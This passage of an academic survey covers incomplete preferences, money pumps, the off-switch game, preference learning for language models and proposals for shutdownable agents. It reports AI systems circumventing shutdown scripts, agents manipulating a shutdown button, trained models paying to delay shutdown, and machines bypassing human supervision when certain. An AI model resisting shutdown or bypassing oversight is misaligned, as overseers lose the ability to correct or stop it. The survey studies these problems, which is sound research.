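5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent goes on to keep the ticket.

The conclusion is strange if the agent is certain that it would keep the ticket, because swapping $41 for the ticket then seems harmless. Gustafsson applies the rule even here. He thinks the puzzlement comes from the idea that an agent with a settled way of breaking ties would be irrational to depart from it. That idea contradicts step 3, which relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach matters to whether a choice is rational.

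Elga's objection to plans relies on much the same principle. In its favour, the lost $41 is a sunk cost, and letting sunk costs influence a decision is usually a mistake. But the usual mistake is sticking with an inferior option because of what one has already spent. Here neither remaining option is inferior, so the agent uses the past only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open. An agent that does this never takes something it disprefers and never ends up with a sure loss. That seems a good enough reason to reject separability for choices between incomparable options, even for an agent that cares only about money.

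### Remembering what one turned down

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) tries to refute this with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given its remaining options. It may then follow any of these plans that was not strictly dominated earlier by another acceptable plan.

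An agent that has swapped $41 for the ticket must keep the ticket, because keeping the $41 dominated the plan of ending up with $40. In Gustafsson's four-stage pump, the agent may decline the first two offers and then either take the ticket or keep its $41. In Elga's example, an agent that has refused bet A must accept bet B. The rule therefore requires the same choices as the planning proposal that Elga rejected, and the objection from Sally's two situations applies to it too.

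Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" with a strict preference in it. He proves the following:

- If no chance events intervene, the agent cannot be forced into a sure loss, even if it chooses myopically by a simpler rule.
- If it follows the new rule, it also avoids losses that are merely permitted. Naive choice is enough for this, and remains so when there are chance events whose probabilities do not depend on the agent's later plans.
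- Sophisticated agents that follow the new rule avoid such losses even when the probabilities do depend on their plans. With the simpler rule, sophistication is not always enough.

The results about chance events assume exact beliefs, so the incompleteness comes only from the agent's values. The results without chance events should still cover the ticket and Elga's bets, because the agent makes all its choices before anyone learns about the coin or the weather, and one can treat the bets as final prizes.

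The rule makes choosing more complicated, because the agent has to remember which options it has turned down or keep a plan that encodes them. Two agents with the same preferences and the same options may also have to act differently because their past choices differ.

### Does the agent still have incomplete preferences?

An agent that refuses to give up its ticket for $40 looks from the outside as if it prefers the ticket. In comments on Petersen's result, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. In his view, what matters is how the agent behaves after picking a plan, even though several plans were acceptable beforehand.

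Petersen replies that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it. The agent might pick another plan if given the same menu again. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

Both are partly right. If an agent chooses one plan for its whole life by E-admissibility and sticks to it, it behaves as if it had one exact probability function from its credal set, although its evidence did not single out that function. The agent therefore acts as if its preferences were complete, even though its judgements remain incomplete. If it chooses the plan by maximality instead, its behaviour need not match any function in the set.

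The situation changes if the agent receives offers it did not foresee. Suppose all offers for its ticket lie between $1 and $99. After refusing $60, the agent cannot later accept $55, since it has already turned down something better. Unforeseen offers can therefore gradually raise the lowest sum it will accept, and Petersen concedes that this can remove some of the agent's freedom. But he proves that the loss is limited if preference and comparability are both transitive. When the options fall into classes whose members are comparable to each other and to nothing outside the class, at least one option from each class stays open. In this example, the agent can still choose between the ticket and the best sum it has been offered, however many offers it receives.

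### Must capable AI agents maximise expected utility?

Some AI safety researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. They argue that sufficiently capable agents will avoid sure losses, and that an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is vulnerable to such losses, so sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility.

Elliott Thornley criticises this argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not show that agents who violate the axioms will suffer sure losses. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that may be false. The money-pump argument for completeness assumes that advanced agents will not adopt a policy of never choosing something worse than an option they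 turned down. Thornley questions this assumption. Petersen's result supports the criticism by showing that such a policy works in a wide range of decision problems.

A defender of completeness can appeal to Gustafsson's forcing pump, but its conclusion is about what rationality requires. A designer who wants an agent to avoid losses can give it a memory, whether or not decision-tree separability is a principle of rationality. Gustafsson also points out that completeness need not be hard to satisfy, even for limited minds. A calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers, and an agent needs only a procedure for ranking options when it compares them. This answers the worry that completeness is impossible, but gives no reason to think an agent will have such a procedure for every pair of options.

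Wentworth models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents and expects them to bargain with one another. With Elga's bets, for example, a member that gives rain a probability of 0.8 opposes bet A and one that gives it 0.1 opposes bet B, but both gain if the committee accepts the two together. Wentworth suspects that an agent would commit in advance to such bargains and so act as if its preferences were more complete, though he says he has not worked through the mathematics. Petersen replies that his rule already excludes every plan the agent could improve on by its own preferences, so a further commitment would gain it nothing. The disagreement matters for Thornley's proposal for agents that do not resist shutdown, because the proposal depends on their preferences staying incomplete.

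Another reply to Thornley is that training may favour complete preferences if it favours simple agents, even though incomplete preferences can be safe from exploitation. For any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one can usually build an equally capable agent with complete ones, which needs no special rule about its past and may be simpler. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it differs from the original claim, and money pumps provide no evidence for it.

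Even if capable agents maximise expected utility, we can predict little about their behaviour from that alone. A utility function can cover whole histories, including the agent's own actions, and not just the resources it ends up with. An agent that paid a dollar to get back what it started with might value the trading itself. Gustafsson recognises that any behaviour would count as rational if outcomes could be described without restriction, so he distinguishes two outcomes only if a rational agent need not be indifferent between them. That restriction may suit a theory of rationality, but it does not limit what an artificial agent could come to care about. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, recommends using several kinds of model for AI systems at least as capable as humans, and suggests that clarifying what goals such a system is likely to develop is sometimes more useful than formally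 modelling how it makes decisions.

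## AI assistants that learn incomplete preferences

One way to settle an AI system's goals is to make it pursue a person's goals instead of its own. The system must then learn what the person wants, and her preferences may be incomplete. Researchers study this problem with assistance games, in which a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine starts out uncertain about these preferences and learns about them from her behaviour.

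In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed an early example. A machine can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth 10 to the person and 0.3 to its being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the person knows what the action is worth and chooses rationally, she will stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is rational, and that it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

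But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, and the machine waits only if e is below 0.3. If the machine is certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so the machine bypasses her if there is any chance that she will make a mistake. Sometimes a machine should bypass the person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

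Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty reduces its value more when the machine has more actions to choose from.

### Learning from a list of preferences

The original game mostly takes the machine's beliefs as given. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, recast it as a formal game of incomplete information. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the recast version treats an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, and that the machine in it never learns her preferences. They use a signalling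 game instead, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The game has four steps:

1. The person has a utility function over acts, which the machine does not know.
2. She sends the machine a list of her preferences between pairs of acts.
3. The machine estimates her utility from the list and considers replacing the status quo with a new act.
4. It implements the new act, does nothing, or defers to her. If it defers, she chooses.

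The person may be noisy, meaning that she adds a random error to the value of each act before comparing them. She therefore makes most of her mistakes between acts of similar value. Let σ be the standard deviation of each error. Suppose that, after reading the list, the machine expects the new act to be better than the status quo by m, with a standard deviation of s. Compared with doing nothing, acting is then worth m, and deferring is worth

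m Φ(m/T) + (s²/T) φ(m/T), where T = √(s² + 2σ²).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ is its density. The table gives the value of deferring when m is 1, so acting is always worth 1.

| Machine's standard deviation s | Rational person (σ = 0) | Noisy person (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (certain) | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.004 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.26 |

Benavoli and colleagues prove one result for each combination, most of which they first published in a conference paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025):

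- If the person is rational and the machine is certain, deferring is exactly as good as the machine's best alternative.
- If the person is noisy and the machine is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If the person is rational and the machine is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If the person is noisy and the machine is uncertain, it depends on the numbers. In the table, the machine acts alone when s is 0.5 and defers when s is 2.

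The third result holds because a rational person always picks the better act. The average value of picking the better act in each case is at least as high as the average value of either act alone.

### What the need for uncertainty means

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a machine must be uncertain about the utility of a person whose choices are noisy to stay under her supervision. This uncertainty is not sufficient, as the value of 0.80 in the table illustrates. The dangerous case is a machine that is certain but wrong, which bypasses the person just as readily as one that is certain and right.

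The theorem rules out only machines that make point predictions and defer to a fallible person because deferring has a better expected result for the person. A designer could still keep a machine that makes point predictions controllable by programming it to ask before every action, however certain it is.

The machine's reason to defer can also be very weak. With a rational person and s = 0.5, deferring is better than acting by only 0.004, so any penalty for asking above that amount reverses the decision. Benavoli and colleagues show that if messages carry any penalty, a machine that has no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the machine for asking.

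The person has no reason to send a dishonest list, because the machine uses it only to serve her. If she could foresee that she would choose the worse act by mistake, however, she might want to mislead the machine to offset that mistake. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be better over repeated games, but leave the proof to later work.

### A thousand simulated people

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated the game 1,000 times. In each run they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it with σ = 1, and gave these to the machine. The machine then computed its posterior, which is its probability distribution over utility functions after seeing the preferences. Computing it exactly is difficult, so they compared four methods:

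- A point estimate keeps only the single most probable utility function. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as equivalent to training a neural network with regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions.
- The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around that estimate.
- Expectation propagation fits a normal distribution by matching averages and variances.
- The fourth method keeps the posterior's skewed shape and draws samples from it.

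The machine with the point estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions, and the sampling method came closest to the optimal ones.

The first finding follows from the theorem, since a point estimate leaves no uncertainty and the simulated people were noisy. The results for the other methods are more informative, because they indicate that a rough estimate of uncertainty can be good enough. But the simulated people's utilities and errors followed the assumptions that the machine used to learn about them. The simulation also used small sets of preferences and no actual language model.

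### Forcing a choice between incomparable options

So far the person has had a single utility function. Suppose instead that a writer uses a machine to draft letters, and cares about both clarity and warmth but has no fixed rate of exchange between them.

| Draft | Clarity | Warmth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| A, improved | 83 | 43 | 63 |

She cannot rank A and B. The improved version of A is better than A in both respects, but she still cannot rank it against B. By the small-improvement test, A and B are incomparable rather than equally good.

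Now suppose she has to choose. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she combines her two utilities using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If her weight on clarity averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the improved A over B whenever the weight is above 0.45, which happens about 69 per cent of the time, and picks B otherwise. But she always picks the improved A over A, because no weight could reverse that preference.

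A machine that assumes the writer has one utility function will treat her choices as noisy, although she has made no mistake. Suppose the machine is certain that the improved A is worth 3 more than B, the difference between their averages. Deferring to her is then worth only 0.69 × 3, or about 2.1, which is less than 3, so the machine replaces B with the improved A without asking. Forcing the writer to choose removes the guarantee that the machine will not avoid a rational person's supervision.

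Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the writer say that neither draft is better, and to have the machine represent her preferences with two utilities. If the machine defers, she keeps the status quo unless the new draft is better in both respects. They state results much like those for a single utility. If the writer is rational, no alternative dominates deferring, meaning none is better on both utilities. If she is noisy and the machine is certain, some alternative always dominates deferring. If she is noisy and the machine is uncertain, whether one does depends on the case.

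Even so, the machine need not defer. If B is the status quo, replacing it with the improved A gives the writer 83 for clarity and 43 for warmth, while deferring leaves her with 50 and 70. Neither result dominates the other, so dominance permits the machine either to defer or to act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but any agent with incomplete preferences needs a further rule of choice to settle on inaction.

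Uncertainty can even give the machine a reason not to defer. Suppose it thinks a new draft is equally likely to gain 10 in clarity and lose 1 in warmth, or to gain 10 in warmth and lose 1 in clarity. The writer would find the drafts incomparable either way and keep the old one, so deferring changes nothing. But acting has an expected gain of 4.5 on both utilities, so it dominates deferring, even though the writer is rational and the machine is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues say their results hold only where one option is strictly better than the other, and this example shows that the results need that restriction. Allowing the writer to answer "neither" prevents her from looking irrational, but it does not always give the machine a reason to consult her about a trade-off.

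### Comparisons in the training of language models

Developers commonly train language models on forced choices, in which a model produces two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into numerical rewards. If two answers have rewards r and q, the probability that the person picks the first is 1/(1 + e^(q − r)) under the Bradley-Terry model. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

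A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does not use a separate reward model but makes the same assumption about choices. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes its data as triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred response, a format that cannot record the answer "neither".

No single scale of rewards fits all three of the writer's comparisons between drafts, because the model treats two incomparable drafts as equally good. She picks A over B half the time, so the model gives them equal rewards. She always picks the improved A over A. Even if we count that as only 99 per cent of the time, the improved A must have a reward about 4.6 higher than A's. The model then predicts that the improved A will also beat B 99 per cent of the time, but it actually wins 69 per cent of the time.

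Benavoli and colleagues call the current procedure "flawed from the start" for this reason. That is too strong in one respect, since forced choices still contain some evidence of incomparability. The writer chooses consistently when one draft is better in both respects and inconsistently when each is better in one, and a model with several utilities could use this pattern. But language models usually learn from many people. If half the people pick A and half pick B, they may all be undecided, or they may have firm and opposite preferences. Letting each person answer "neither" would help distinguish these cases.

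The answer "neither" would still need interpreting. Benavoli and colleagues also model a person with one utility function who cannot tell two acts apart when their values are close. She would answer "neither" as well, but a large enough improvement to either act would make her prefer that act. A person with several utilities may still be unable to choose after a large improvement in one respect, because the trade-off remains.

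The theorems about deference concern a machine that maximises a particular person's expected utility and decides whether to consult her. Training a language model to produce highly rewarded answers does not by itself make it such a machine, so the theorems do not apply directly to these models.

### Learning several utilities at once

A machine can learn a person's incomplete preferences by estimating her choice function from a list of menus and the options she kept from each. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) presents a method that estimates how many utilities underlie a person's choices and the values of those utilities. The method outperformed the best existing methods in the paper's simulations.

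A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. It can express the expectation that similar acts have similar utilities without assuming a particular formula. The machine starts with one such distribution for each utility function. It then gives less probability to functions that fit the person's choices badly. If it assumes that she makes no mistakes, it gives zero probability to functions that contradict her choices.

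In an example from Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's paper, each act is a number between 1 and 9, and the person has two hidden utilities.

| Act | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

A person offered acts 2.8 and 6.8 keeps only 6.8, because it is better on both of her utilities. She keeps both acts when offered 5.2 and 6.8, because each is better on one utility. The machine has only her choices to learn from. A pair of candidate utilities fits these two choices if both utilities rank 6.8 above 2.8 and they rank 5.2 and 6.8 in opposite orders. After 100 choices among 60 acts, the machine had recovered the shapes of both utilities.

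The machine cannot recover the acts' exact values on either scale, because stretching a scale without changing the order of the acts would leave every choice the same. This matters for deference because the expected gain from acting depends on how much the acts differ in value, not only on their order. If people make mistakes, these provide some information about the size of the differences, because mistakes are more frequent between acts of similar value. Without mistakes, the machine's estimates of the sizes depend on its initial assumptions.

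With larger menus, the machine must also assume a rule for how the person chooses, such as maximality or E-admissibility, with her utilities replacing the probabilities in a credal set. From three options with utilities (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), maximality keeps all three, while E-admissibility rejects (4, 4). Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that E-admissibility requires less consistency. Under maximality, if she keeps an option from each of two menus, she must also keep it when the menus are combined. E-admissibility allows her to reject it, as happens with (4, 4), which she would keep if offered with only one of the other options.

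### Exact beliefs about inexact preferences

The machine in these models has a single probability distribution over the person's utilities, so its beliefs are exact even though the preferences it learns are incomplete. One criticism is that it should use a set of probabilities instead. Benavoli and colleagues answer by distinguishing how a machine learns from what it learns about. A machine can use exact Bayesian methods to learn a person's incomplete preferences, as the two-utility example shows, or even her lower previsions.

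The distinction is sound, but it does not justify the machine's exact starting point. With little evidence about a person, the machine is like someone asked for the exact probability that an untested coin will land heads. Suppose its credal set contains two beliefs from the earlier table, one with s = 0.5 and the other with s = 2. If the person is rational, deferring is best under both beliefs, so the recommendation to defer is robust. If she is noisy, acting is best under the first belief and deferring under the second, so the machine's judgements no longer determine which it should do.

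Most of the criticisms that Benavoli and colleagues answer come from the philosopher Sven Neth. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), he gives two reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

The first reason resembles the case of the cautious agent that would pay not to hear whether two coins match. It is weaker in the simplest off-switch game, where the person is known to be rational and so picks the better outcome whatever the action is worth. Deferring is then at least as good as acting in every state, so even a machine that tends to avoid information has no reason not to defer. The first reason matters more when the person may err, or when the machine must decide for itself after gathering evidence.

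Benavoli and colleagues answer the second reason by including people's errors in the model, but the machine may be wrong about the errors too. In the table, it values deferring to the noisy person at 1.26 when s is 2. If it mistakenly believed that σ was 3 instead of 1, it would value deferring at 0.92 and act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed the effects of a mistaken model as a question for later work. They also noted that a machine with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

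Some of the other replies are stronger. In response to the objection that people violate the independence axiom, Benavoli and colleagues say that their machine learns the value of whole acts, without splitting it into probabilities and utilities of outcomes. It could therefore learn the preferences of someone who chooses the way Allais found people do. In response to the objection that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, they cite their simulation, in which approximations did well. They accept that how a machine should update its beliefs over time is still an open question, especially when its description of the world changes.

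They also concede a point raised by Garber and colleagues, who consider a machine and a person with different beliefs. For example, if the machine knows that the recipient of a letter has just been bereaved and the writer does not, she may rationally reject the warmer draft, although it would serve her better. The machine can then expect a better result from bypassing her, even if it is uncertain about her values and knows that she is rational.

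### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the aim of the assistance game itself. They agree that a single utility function misrepresents people, and cite experiments that found some preferences are incomplete. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. They recommend representing such preferences with several utilities or with ranges of utility, much as Benavoli and colleagues do.

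But they do not think that preferences are basic. In their account, a person evaluates options using concepts such as helpfulness or beauty, weighs these evaluations against one another where she can, and only then decides. A record of her choices omits her reasons, which a machine needs to predict what she would endorse in a new situation. Learning several utilities only partly solves this problem. The two curves in Benavoli and colleagues' example reproduce the person's choices, but the method does not ensure that each curve corresponds to a value she would recognise as her own.

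Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Benavoli and colleagues reply that they do not fully endorse the utilitarian aim of maximising preferences, and that analysing it philosophically is beyond the scope of their paper.

The two approaches give the machine different reasons to defer to the writer. In the assistance game, the machine consults her when it expects her choice to improve the result. A standard for assistants could require it to consult her before sending a letter in her name, even if it were certain which draft was better. This rule would cover cases where the machine is certain or the drafts are incomparable, in which the theorems give it no reason to ask, but the people negotiating the standard would have to decide when the machine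 may act alone.

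## Shutdown instructions and lexical priority

A machine in the assistance game may have no reason to let a person switch it off if it misjudges her values or her reliability. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition rules out an agent that does nothing. In experiments, some leading language models got around a shutdown script to finish a task, though Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that clearer instructions removed or reduced this behaviour in most of them.

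### Why an agent may care about the button

Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. It values what it expects to achieve at 10 if it keeps running and at 4 if it shuts down. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, lowering the probability is worth 9.4, and raising it is worth 4.6. The agent will therefore try to stop the person from pressing the button, and will give up as much as 2.4 in value to do so. If the two values were swapped, it would try to get the person to press it.

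Thornley's first theorem extends this result to agents without numerical utilities. An agent that prefers what follows when nobody presses the button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind the theorem, including transitivity, planning by working backwards from predicted later choices, and indifference to interference, meaning the agent cares about what follows but not about whether it has tampered with the button.

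According to the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Completeness matters here because an agent with complete and transitive preferences might be indifferent between continuing and shutting down, but any small change in the value of continuing would end that indifference.

The third theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. For example, an agent that counts later gains at 40 per cent of their value would not give up 1 unit now for a later gain of 2.4 units, while an agent that counts them at 90 per cent would give up as much as 2.16 units.

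*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes completeness as a condition of all these theorems. Thorstad does not list completeness among the conditions of the first theorem, which seems not to need it because the theorem covers any agent that already has a preference about the button. But without completeness, a useful agent need not have such a preference, and Thornley's own proposal makes use of this.

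Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real systems from the theorems. His dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks, and an artificial agent might also behave differently once somebody has asked it to shut down. It might take the request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, as in the assistance game, or it might want to respect the request. In the second case it violates the assumption of indifference to interference. Thornley argues that an aversion to manipulating the button would be hard to train. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an explicit warning. He is right that the theorems do not show which preferences trained agents will have, but a designer who is unsure about that still has a reason to look for preferences that make shutdown safe.

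### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long before shutdown. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

Suppose an agent analysing a dataset can stop after 50,000 steps with a score of 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with a score of 9 or 7. Under POST, it prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but has no preference between stopping early and stopping late, whatever the scores. By the small-improvement test, this lack of preference is incompleteness rather than indifference, because raising the late score from 7 to 9 does not make the agent prefer to stop late.

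Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies POST therefore picks a shutdown time at random and then does the best it can in that time.

Usually, though, an agent can only change the chances of being shut down at different times. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a further property called neutrality. Take two options that leave some chance of the same shutdown times. If the first is at least as good as the second given each of those times, and better given at least one, a neutral agent chooses the first. One of Cullen and colleagues' test cases, in which a model summarises a legal case, illustrates this:

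| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.10 |
| Work to delay shutdown | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score works to delay shutdown, but a neutral agent does not, because the effort lowers its score at both shutdown times. The proposal depends on resistance lowering the score at least slightly, because otherwise neutrality would not determine whether the agent resists.

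The neutral agent applies the sure-thing principle to an event that its choice affects. Thorstad compares this agent to a tax dodger who ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. This reasoning is a mistake for the tax dodger, but Thornley wants agents to reason this way about shutdown, because an agent that ignores its influence over when it is shut down has no reason to use resources to change that time.

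### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward for this purpose and tested it on simple agents that move around a grid. Each agent repeats the same task many times. Its reward in each run is its score divided by the best possible score for the run length it chose, so length alone does not raise the reward. The reward also shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

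For example, suppose each earlier choice of a length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. After three short runs and one long one, another short run gets 0.729 of its usual reward and another long run gets 0.9, apart from a factor common to both. The agent cannot tell the runs apart, so it cannot plan to alternate, and its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability. The agents in the first experiment learned to do this while still performing well in runs of each length.

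Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks, trained by two standard methods of reinforcement learning. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers measured randomness on a scale from 0, for an agent that always picks the same run length, to 1, for an agent that picks each of two lengths half the time. On new grids, conventionally trained agents scored 0 and the randomising agents scored 0.75 and 0.77. The randomising agents also collected 74 per cent of the coins available in their chosen time, compared with 67 and 64 per cent for the conventional agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomness stopped the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

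They also trained four language models on 2,048 prompts, most of which offered two shutdown times and two qualities of work. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, on a test where a perfectly even chooser would average about 0.90. The models almost always chose the better work available for the shutdown time they picked.

Becoming neutral as well was a harder test for the models, because the training prompts had not involved chances. In their first version, in April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that the training roughly halved the average probability of influencing shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model. They later found that the order of the options partly explained some of their results. On 7 October 2026 they published a rerun with larger models, randomly ordered options and a short passage of reasoning before each answer. The table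 gives the percentage of answers in which the model paid to delay shutdown. In the low-gain cases, delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6.

| Model | Main test, conventional training | Main test, new training | Low gain, conventional training | Low gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
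| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

A neutral agent would never give anything up to delay shutdown. The training moved all four models towards neutrality, but each still made that trade in about two thirds or more of its answers on the main test.

The training seems to have done more than make the models' choices noisier. Cullen and colleagues argue that noise pushes a choice between two options towards 50 per cent but cannot push it below, and Qwen3-14B fell below 50 per cent in the low-gain cases. Granite 4.2 8B also fell below 50 per cent, but only just, and it failed to finish up to 12 per cent of its answers on one of the tests. The trained models also still delayed shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when this improved their score at one time without lowering it at the other. However, Cullen and colleagues could not compare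 the trained models with an equally random alternative, because no amount of ordinary sampling noise they tried made a model as random as their training did.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent can collect more coins if it presses a button that gives it three extra moves. An agent that satisfies POST presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. The published measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total score would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful".

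Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. The random choice matters only if the agent can determine its shutdown time. In most real work, every option leaves some chance of each shutdown time, and a neutral agent then reliably takes an option that is better at all of those times. This answers part of the objection. But a neutral agent would still refuse to spend effort asking for more computing time, which is one of the actions in the tests, and the people it works for might often want it to ask.

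Another worry is that an agent might create other agents that resist shutdown on its behalf. In a reply to a reader, one of the team behind *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone does not prevent this. But an exact copy of the agent would also be neutral, and making a capable agent that is not neutral would probably require a new training process. A neutral agent would also not give anything up to hide such a project if hiding it only delayed shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice it.

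### Putting the instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues take a different route, which gives up the Archimedean axiom. In their basic result the machine's preferences are complete. Each option is a pair (a, x), where a is 1 if the machine shuts down and 0 if it keeps running, and x is what it does about its task. A person has told the machine either to shut down or to keep running. They impose three conditions:

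- S1: if the instruction is to shut down, every option that keeps the machine running is worse than those that obey.
- S2: if the instruction is to keep running, every option that shuts the machine down is worse than those that obey.
- S3: the machine's ranking of task results does not depend on whether it shuts down, and its ranking of running and shutting down does not depend on the task.

Given S3, we can write the utility of an option as v(a) + w(x), where v(a) is the term for shutdown and w(x) is the term for the task. Let d be the largest difference in w between any two task results. To satisfy S1 whatever the task, v(1) must be greater than v(0) + d. To satisfy S2, v(0) must be greater than v(1) + d. These cannot both be true, so fixed values for being on and off cannot satisfy both S1 and S2. The machine's utility must instead include a bonus for obeying whichever instruction it has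 received. Its preference about shutdown is then conditional on the instruction, like the dog's preference in Thorstad's example.

A bonus larger than d is enough for one task, but not if the machine can disobey once and then complete many tasks. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 11 outweighs any one task, but two tasks together can outweigh the bonus. An infinite bonus creates another problem, because infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 0, so good and bad work have the same total value.

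Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers compared in order, like the layers of a lexicographic probability. The first number is 1 if the machine obeys and 0 if it does not, and the second is the total value of its tasks. Suppose someone has told the machine to shut down:

| Option | Task value | Bonus of 11 | Infinite bonus | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
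| Save the work and shut down | 2 | 13 | ∞ | (1, 2) |
| Shut down without saving | 0 | 11 | ∞ | (1, 0) |
| Keep running and finish one task | 10 | 10 | 10 | (0, 10) |
| Keep running and finish three tasks | 30 | 30 | 30 | (0, 30) |

With a bonus of 11, the machine keeps running to finish three tasks. With an infinite bonus, it shuts down but has no preference about whether to save the work. With two layers, it saves the work and shuts down. Philosophers call this ordering lexical priority, meaning that one requirement takes precedence over another no matter how many violations of the second result. Benavoli and colleagues suggest extending it to language models, so that a developer's instructions take priority over a user's, and compliance with shutdown takes priority over both.

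They present non-Archimedean preferences as necessary for solving the shutdown problem. In their model, this is true if the number of tasks is unlimited. If a designer knows that the machine can never gain more than 1,000 by disobeying, a bonus of 1,001 for obeying gives the same ranking of certain outcomes as the two layers do.

### Both routes in one set of gambles

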